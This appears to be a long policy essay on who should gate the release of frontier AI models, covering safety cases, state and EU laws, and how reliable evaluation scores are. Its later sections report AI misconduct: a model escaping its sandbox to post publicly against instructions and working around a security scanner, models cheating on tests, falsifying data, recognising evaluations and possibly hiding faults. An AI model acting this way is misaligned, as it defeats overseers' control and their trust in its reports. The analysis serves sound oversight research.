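Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators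 the same access as employees.

Some researchers have also suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument for why the system may be dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical. They note that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that these were originally meant to replace safety cases.

There is little evidence about how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but that few studies have tested this and the nature of risk makes such studies difficult. Outside review can also fail. According to Haddon-Cave, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved BAE Systems' work without reading its reports. An outside reviewer's approval therefore offers little assurance unless the reviewer has the time, access and expertise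 to find mistakes.

The evidence for making named people responsible is no stronger. After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence made individual senior officers, called duty holders, personally responsible for air safety. This gives those officers a good reason to ask questions, but major accidents are too rare for a few safe years to show that the policy worked. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, but OpenAI did not need a formal safety case to make that decision.

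### Scores that show when an argument has expired

A safety case holds only as long as its assumptions do, and scores can help a developer notice when an assumption has failed. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement in the software and prompts that people use with the model, and for further training with up to 10% of the computation used in the first stage of training. If the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. Compute is a weak indicator of harm, but it works well as a signal that the safety case needs to be replaced.

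A developer can treat a capability score the same way. In the cyber example, suppose the safety argument depends on the model's true success rate staying below 10% all year. Each month, the developer repeats the 60 attacks with the best tools then available. The developer can still be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10% if the model breaks into one network, but not if it breaks into two, so the second success is the tripwire.

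How the developer responds should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A model whose true rate was still only 1% would break into two or more networks in about 12% of such tests, so it would make little sense to withdraw the model permanently after one bad month. The developer could limit access for a few days while it ran a larger test, and write a new argument if that test confirmed the result.

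Pistillo would also let safety cases change the framework. A developer would commit to writing safety cases at set milestones, choose its safeguards based partly on the level of confidence in those cases, and revise its thresholds when a case exposed a weakness in them. This would help keep thresholds up to date, but it would also give a developer that disliked a threshold a respectable way to argue for changing it.

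OpenAI has proposed a similar arrangement for the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to cross an agreed capability limit. A score would determine when a company had to make its safety argument, and the company could continue only if the argument was good enough. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

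## The view that an outside body should hold the gate

A developer that releases a model keeps the revenue, while strangers would suffer much of the harm if the model helped someone attack a hospital or make a toxin. People who favour an outside gate conclude that the developer should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable, and should not judge whether its own model is within the limit. An outside body could do either job, with or without the power to stop a release.

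### What the developer leaves out of the sum

Suppose again that a needless delay does one unit of harm and releasing a dangerous model does 99, so the cost rule sets the threshold for blocking at a 1% chance of danger. If the developer bears all the harm of a delay but only four of the 99 units, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, blocking it has an expected loss of 0.9 units. Releasing it has an expected loss of 0.4 units for the developer but 9.9 for everyone together. The developer would therefore release it, even if its staff were honest and careful.

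In principle, liability could fix this without an outside gate, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm would choose the 1% threshold itself. But a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and victims would have to prove that the model caused it.

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but regard regulators as "the most legitimate actors" to define them, because these should reflect what society will accept. They point to industries that already consider other people when setting limits. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits for risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

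Few developers describe much independent checking inside the company either. When Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit. In other high-risk industries, risk officers and internal auditors help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

### Speed, expertise, secrecy and competition

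Opponents of an outside gate doubt that any agency could keep up with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the file. At the FDA's pace, a regulator would still be examining the first Astra long after OpenAI had built its successors. Slow reviews would also delay safety repairs if each repaired model needed a new approval.

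An agency would also need people who can test frontier models, and many of them work for the developers. Illinois delayed its audit requirement until 2028, which gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. One proposal would have the federal government license independent verification organisations, which developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea (DLA Piper, 2026). Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors, but an auditor would still depend on the developer for business.

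Secrecy is hard to reconcile with careful checking. Every outsider with access to an unreleased model might leak it, so developers want to limit what reviewers can copy or take away. Those limits make it harder for a reviewer to repeat an analysis or ask a colleague about it.

One objection to a strict national gate is that it slows the country's own developers while foreign rivals carry on. This applies more to a gate on training than to one on sales, since a country can apply its sales rules to imported models too. But a sales rule would do little to stop a criminal abroad from using a foreign model to attack the country.

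Together, these are good reasons not to require developers to get permission for every update. They are weaker reasons to oppose outside review of the few models that reach a level such as Critical, where OpenAI already accepts delays.

### The EU's compute threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is automatically presumed to pose systemic risk if it reaches the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. A recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that developers can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance.

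The developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The compute count thus puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the Commission, as EY (2025) explains, decides whether the arguments are good enough. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer failed to report.

Crossing the threshold brings extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing its risks, but does not hold up a release. A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework that satisfies set criteria.

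The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can request that a developer reduce a risk if their evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". They can also request that the developer restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. They may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and independent experts can carry out the evaluation for them, according to a recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*.

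Under Article 101 of the Act, a developer that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market, but developers don't need its permission to release a model there. No test score triggers a withdrawal automatically, and a withdrawal can't retrieve copies the public has already downloaded.

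### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models with much of the same wording. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that complies with one of these laws has already done much of the work of complying with the others, although Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state laws.

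California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover capability thresholds, but the developers choose them. By the time they release a model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

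The state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including a breach of the developer's own framework. The law gives nobody the power to delay or forbid a release.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that solves 60% or more of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 65%. It could withhold the model, or it could release it, publish the result and risk a fine. It could also raise its limit to 70% and release the model before announcing the change, because the law allows 30 days after a change to publish the new framework and a justification. A court might reject that tactic.

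Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis published by the California Legislature.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) removed that prohibition and made the act much closer to California's law. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

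The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The final law does not require an outside audit, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

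New York does require developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's equivalent provision. A new state office can write rules to implement the law and can add reporting requirements. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it may deploy a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers matters such as owners, addresses and contact details, not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

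Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer can require the review to take place on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

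These are useful protections, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The audit also happens only once a year, so it may come months after a release.

MultiState describes the audit as the part of the law that starts late, in 2028, but the statute's duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. A disclosure requirement like New York's starts a year earlier and has the same penalty of $1,000 a day. Maximum fines for other violations are also the same as New York's, at $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

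| Law | Who chooses the safety limits | Can anyone stop a release on safety grounds? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Legislators set the compute threshold; developers set their own capability thresholds | No approval needed, but the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developer | No | $1 million per violation |
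| New York RAISE Act | Developer | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | No | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. A company that cared only about money might prefer paying the fine to delaying a release by a week.

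### Why a precise promise is riskier than a vague one

All three state laws penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. A promise to release only models whose risks are appropriately mitigated is much more open to legal dispute than a numerical limit, which is easy to check against a test result.

Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that it will one day want to release a model that its framework would stop. The Attorney General could prove a breach 90% of the time if the framework's limit were precise, but only 5% of the time if it were vague. With a fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $180,000 under the precise limit and $10,000 under the vague one.

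These probabilities are invented, but they show why a larger fine might not help. With a $10 million fine, the maximum in California's earlier draft, the vague wording would save the developer $1.7 million instead of $170,000. A larger fine gives the developer more reason to keep its promise, but also more reason to word it vaguely. A developer could also write a precise limit that is too loose to stop any model it expects to build.

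The ban on misleading statements fills only part of this gap. All three laws prohibit a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. When the framework is vague, a developer can more easily believe in good faith that it has complied.

OpenAI's choice of documents fits the incentive. It designated its Frontier Governance Framework, not its Preparedness Framework, as the one that California's law covers. Under the designated framework, a finding that a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires, so it could argue that breaching that document alone does not violate the law.

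This does not show that OpenAI chose its words to avoid fines. The Frontier Governance Framework also has to satisfy EU rules, and OpenAI explains that the two documents use different definitions. Developers were also publishing vague frameworks before California's law introduced the penalties.

Legislators could reduce the incentive to choose vague limits by requiring a minimum level of precision. New York's "in detail" requirement is a step in that direction, although a long description can still avoid numbers. Alternatively, an outside body could set the thresholds, as US nuclear regulators do for the indicators that help them decide how closely to inspect a plant. The developer could then no longer choose a vague limit, but it would have more reason to produce a flattering test result, so somebody independent would also need to check the tests.

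### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but as of early October it was voluntary and had no legal force. If a company ignored it, the White House would have to rely on persuasion or other influence over the company.

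Federal testing before release has also depended on agreements with developers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to do research and suggest safety improvements, but it did not announce any power to hold a model back. Two years later, OpenAI presented its plan to have government agencies test Astra as one of its own precautions.

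Some developers have also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made that commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. OpenAI reached agreements with Apollo Research and three other assessors in November.

Apollo's main power under its agreement is to publish what it finds. The threat of bad publicity might persuade OpenAI to delay a model, but it doesn't give Apollo the power to stop one. An evaluator that hoped for another assignment after its four months might also hesitate to antagonize OpenAI.

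### Drug approval: permission before sale

US drug law is much closer to what supporters of an outside gate want. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company pays for and runs the trials, but FDA staff examine the data and decide.

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application inadequate, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the company withdrew its application. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and companies have to prove that it works.

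Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market under a rule that let drugs through after 60 days unless the FDA objected, but only because she kept finding reasons to object. If an AI regulator were short of staff, the default could matter more than the risk threshold, because a similar 60-day rule would let through models that nobody had had time to examine.

The 1962 rule has the opposite weakness, since patients can die while they wait for approval. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the faster reviews saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons took at most about 56,000. Much of the harm from delay could therefore be avoided by hiring more reviewers, without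 lowering the standard of proof.

The FDA also approves drugs that it shouldn't. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, the FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

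An outside body also has its own reason to misjudge the harms, because the public may blame an official for a disaster but rarely for a useful product that arrived late. In the earlier example, if an official gave full weight to the harm from a miss but only a tenth of the proper weight to the harm from a needless delay, the threshold for blocking would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. This could produce the excessive strictness that Montazerhodjat and Lo found for the deadliest diseases. Such strictness would do more harm than good for ordinary AI models, but it would be easier to defend for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people.

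### The Boeing 737 MAX: letting the manufacturer check itself

Aircraft makers in the US also need approval before they can sell a new design. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees make many of the safety findings on the agency's behalf. This is a natural answer to the objection about expertise, since few outsiders know an aircraft as well as the people who built it. An AI regulator with too few experts might be tempted to do the same.

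Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), its report on the crashes, that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Boeing didn't tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had considered the result catastrophic. The committee also cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

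In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, also found that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess it independently. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA received information about it in fragments, through separate groups.

The inquiries disagreed about whether delegation itself was the mistake. An expert committee appointed by the US transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should be improved rather than replaced. None of these findings proves that FAA engineers would have caught the fault if they had done all the work themselves.

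The FAA also didn't always act firmly when it had the facts. After the first crash, its analysis suggested that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA had warned pilots, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and grounded it only after the second crash.

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, managers may not interfere with their work, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. Illinois's audit rules similarly protect the auditor's independence, but they are weaker on changes to the product. A developer must publish new test results when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer defines in its own framework which changes are large enough to count.

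## Whether the scores track the danger

A regulator that relied on a bad test would make the same mistakes as a developer that did. The case for letting a score block a release by itself therefore depends on how closely the score tracks the danger, whether a regulator or a developer uses it.

A developer can reduce sampling error by asking more questions, but this doesn't help if the test measures something other than the danger, the test is broken, the model behaves differently when tested, or the developer has tuned the model to the test.

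### What the tests leave out

Few developers commit to looking for dangers that their tests don't already cover. Most developers scored close to zero on this in Stelling and colleagues' review.

Existing tests missed the failures of OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the model often kept trying when it met a restriction in its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while earlier models usually stopped. Shorter tasks gave it little chance to show this behavior. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted publicly. In another case, it worked around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. A test of short tasks could have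 rated this model obedient, but that rating would have been accurate only for short tasks.

Besides building new tests from these incidents, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, gave users more control, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

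One of those was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. It timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since it restored limited access, which is encouraging, but only several weeks had passed.

A test can also leave out the people who will use the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of only 128 responses, six models answered medical questions competently in English, but the smaller models' competence did not carry over to a second language. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that safety depends on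 who is using a system and why, which most tests ignore.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI examined whether a common kind of safety test predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. The test uses difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Among the kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A method that used ordinary past conversations got it right 92% of the time.

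### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when everyone agrees on what a model did in a test, the scoring rule can determine whether the model crosses a threshold. METR (2026) found this in June when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

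The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
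| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

If a gate blocked any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under the usual rule and fail under the other two.

How a tester should score cheating depends on the danger being measured. To learn how long a job the model can finish honestly, a tester should count cheating as failure. But exploiting a bug takes skill, so it should not lower the model's danger score in a gate against hacking or escape. Counting cheating as success can also mislead, because a model that finds the answer to a week-long programming task hasn't shown that it can do a week of programming. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. A developer would do better to report cheating as a separate score and to choose the scoring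 rule before the test.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That judgement may well have been right, but people reached it by weighing other evidence after the planned measurement had failed.

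The wording of a task can matter as much as the scoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the model would attack outside targets during simulated hacking exercises. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A gate with a 5% limit would block the model under the first wording but not the second.

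### Broken coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model's solution must pass tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI helped create the set and treats progress in this kind of work as relevant to its Preparedness Framework.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had serious faults. Many tests rejected correct solutions because they required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that the model had not been asked to add. The faulty problems found make up about 16% of the whole set, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

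The benchmark also had the opposite problem. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so they had seen at least part of the benchmark in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

These faults bias a score in different directions. Where a high score means danger, an unfairly strict test understates a model's ability and may let a dangerous model through, while a leaked answer overstates ability and may block a safe one. The developer can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

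OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. An automated review with a final human judgement found 27.4% of its 731 public tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers found 34.1%. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least 10 broken tasks for every 100 in the set. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. On others, a model might have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

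A good benchmark can still give a wrong score if someone sets it up badly. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, after finding a misconfiguration. The correction would have come too late for a release gate that used the original scores.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

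Measures of awareness also have errors. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed came from which model wrote them, and that this could change the models' ranking.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one study of openly available models, awareness expressed in their reasoning had little effect on their behaviour. In another, it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

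A model could also behave worse if it believes that nothing in the test is real. During the UK institute's hacking exercises, Astra often considered the possibility that the exercises weren't real, and the institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

In one of Apollo Research's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. An automatic gate would record a large improvement. But Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

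Suppose a model behaves well in 60 test runs out of 60. If it cannot recognise the tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below about 5%. If it recognises half of them, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 runs count as evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the runs provide no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

A developer can't simply apply this correction, because it doesn't know how many tests the model recognised. By reading the model's reasoning, the developer can find only the cases where the model mentions recognising a test, and Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they know they are being tested.

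OpenAI had both models continue the same 54,218 tasks from its employees' work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned being tested. This makes it less likely that expressed awareness of testing caused the improvement, but it doesn't rule out an effect from awareness the models didn't express.

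All this weakens passing scores as evidence more than failing ones. A model that misbehaves while it suspects a test has still shown that it can misbehave, but a model that behaves well may be doing so only because it suspects a test. That is a reason to let a bad score block a release without treating a good score as enough to approve one.

### Scores from AI judges

Many of these scores come from AI judges. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), two AI judges each rated the same answers as harmful or harmless, and their ratings matched on 88.5% of one set and 93.3% of another.

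That sounds high, but it is not enough for a gate whose threshold lies close to the result. On 1,448 pairs of answers, the judges gave these rates of harm:

| Language requested for the answer | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50.3% | 48.7% |
| The language of the page the model had read | 57.4% | 54.1% |

Both judges found more harm in the second row, so here they were fairly reliable for comparing the rows. But a threshold depends on the absolute score, and the judges differed on that. With a limit of 55%, one would pass those answers and the other would fail them.

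Smaller judges can do much worse. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, built a compliance gate that excludes any model whose score is too low, and tested four small models as its judges. They agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert had only 49 test cases and used models that run on a laptop, so the figures don't apply to the judges that frontier developers use. For larger systems, Dussert suggests that a person should review cases where the judges disagree, which seems sensible.

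Two model judges can agree and both be wrong, because they may share a blind spot. To correct for a judge's mistakes, a developer needs some answers with reliable labels, but people don't always agree on how to label them. The human raters in *Safety That Does Not Transfer* agreed poorly about which answers were harmful until the researchers applied a rule for settling disputes, which they had written after seeing the disagreement.

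### Picking the best of ten versions

A developer can get a misleading score from a sound test without intending to cheat, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. That version is probably better than average, but its score is probably also partly due to luck.

Suppose ten versions have true safety scores that vary around an average of 80, and the test adds a random error to each. If both follow a bell curve, then on average:

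real improvement = measured improvement × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. If V and E are equal, half of the measured improvement is real.

With a standard deviation of two points for each, the highest-scoring of the ten versions will score about 84.4 on average, but its true score will average only 82.2. A developer with a pass mark of 84 would often release a version whose true score is below the mark. With 100 versions, the top scorer would average about 87.1 and have a true score of about 83.5, so the gap between measured and true scores grows as the developer tries more versions.

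The developer can reduce this effect by testing each version more thoroughly. If it averages four independent tests, E falls to a quarter of its original value and 80% of the measured improvement is real. But averaging reduces only random error. If every test gives higher scores for the same irrelevant habit, the version that shows the habit most will score highest.

One such habit is writing long medical answers, which have more chances to satisfy HealthBench's marking criteria. OpenAI therefore reports scores adjusted for length. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trails it by 57.0 to 56.5 afterward.

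Training a model against a test can make it safer if what it learns carries over to other situations. OpenAI found that when its long-running model improved on the tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. But a model may learn only to avoid detection. The visibility of GPT-5.6 Sol's faults partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them.

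### Held-out tests, fresh tests and outside replication

Developers usually guard against tuning with a held-out test, which they don't use for training or for choosing between versions. The test stops being held out once they use its results to decide what to change. Questions published online can leak into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

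Another protection is to write new tests after training ends. OpenAI did this for two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI could not have trained Astra on that test, so the improvement is more convincing than one on an old benchmark. However, a new test has no earlier scores to help the developer choose a threshold, and a model may still recognise it as a test.

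Outside replication can catch misreported scores, but it can miss flaws in the benchmark itself. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced the SWE-bench Pro score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score correctly, but about 30% of the tasks were broken, so the replication doesn't show that the score meant much.

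Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. Apollo compared Astra's awareness with GPT-5.5's because it could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. Under their agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its report, though it did not change its conclusions as a result. METR warned readers not to treat such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Williams and colleagues avoid some of these problems by making the test resemble ordinary use. The developer takes past conversations, removes everything after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It classified the simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

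That advantage may not last. In 9.6% of cases in the later simulation with employees' tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models.

Outsiders can use a version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Williams and colleagues found that, 63.9% of the time, this version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. Its average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data.

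Detecting very rare harms still requires enormous tests. OpenAI calculated that a test of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of catching a failure only if the failure occurs in at least about three of every 100,000 conversations.

### Testing a score against harm after release

The best way to find out whether a score predicts harm is to write down the prediction, release the model and count how often the harm occurs. Williams and colleagues came close to this with GPT-5.4. They fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at data from real use, but they had updated their method after the model's release.

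Across three models, the forecast rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates, both on a logarithmic scale. This mostly shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, which matter most when deciding whether to block a release.

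One forecast badly underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", which is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model, even though its real rate was more than three times the limit. The researchers blame most of their largest errors on differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

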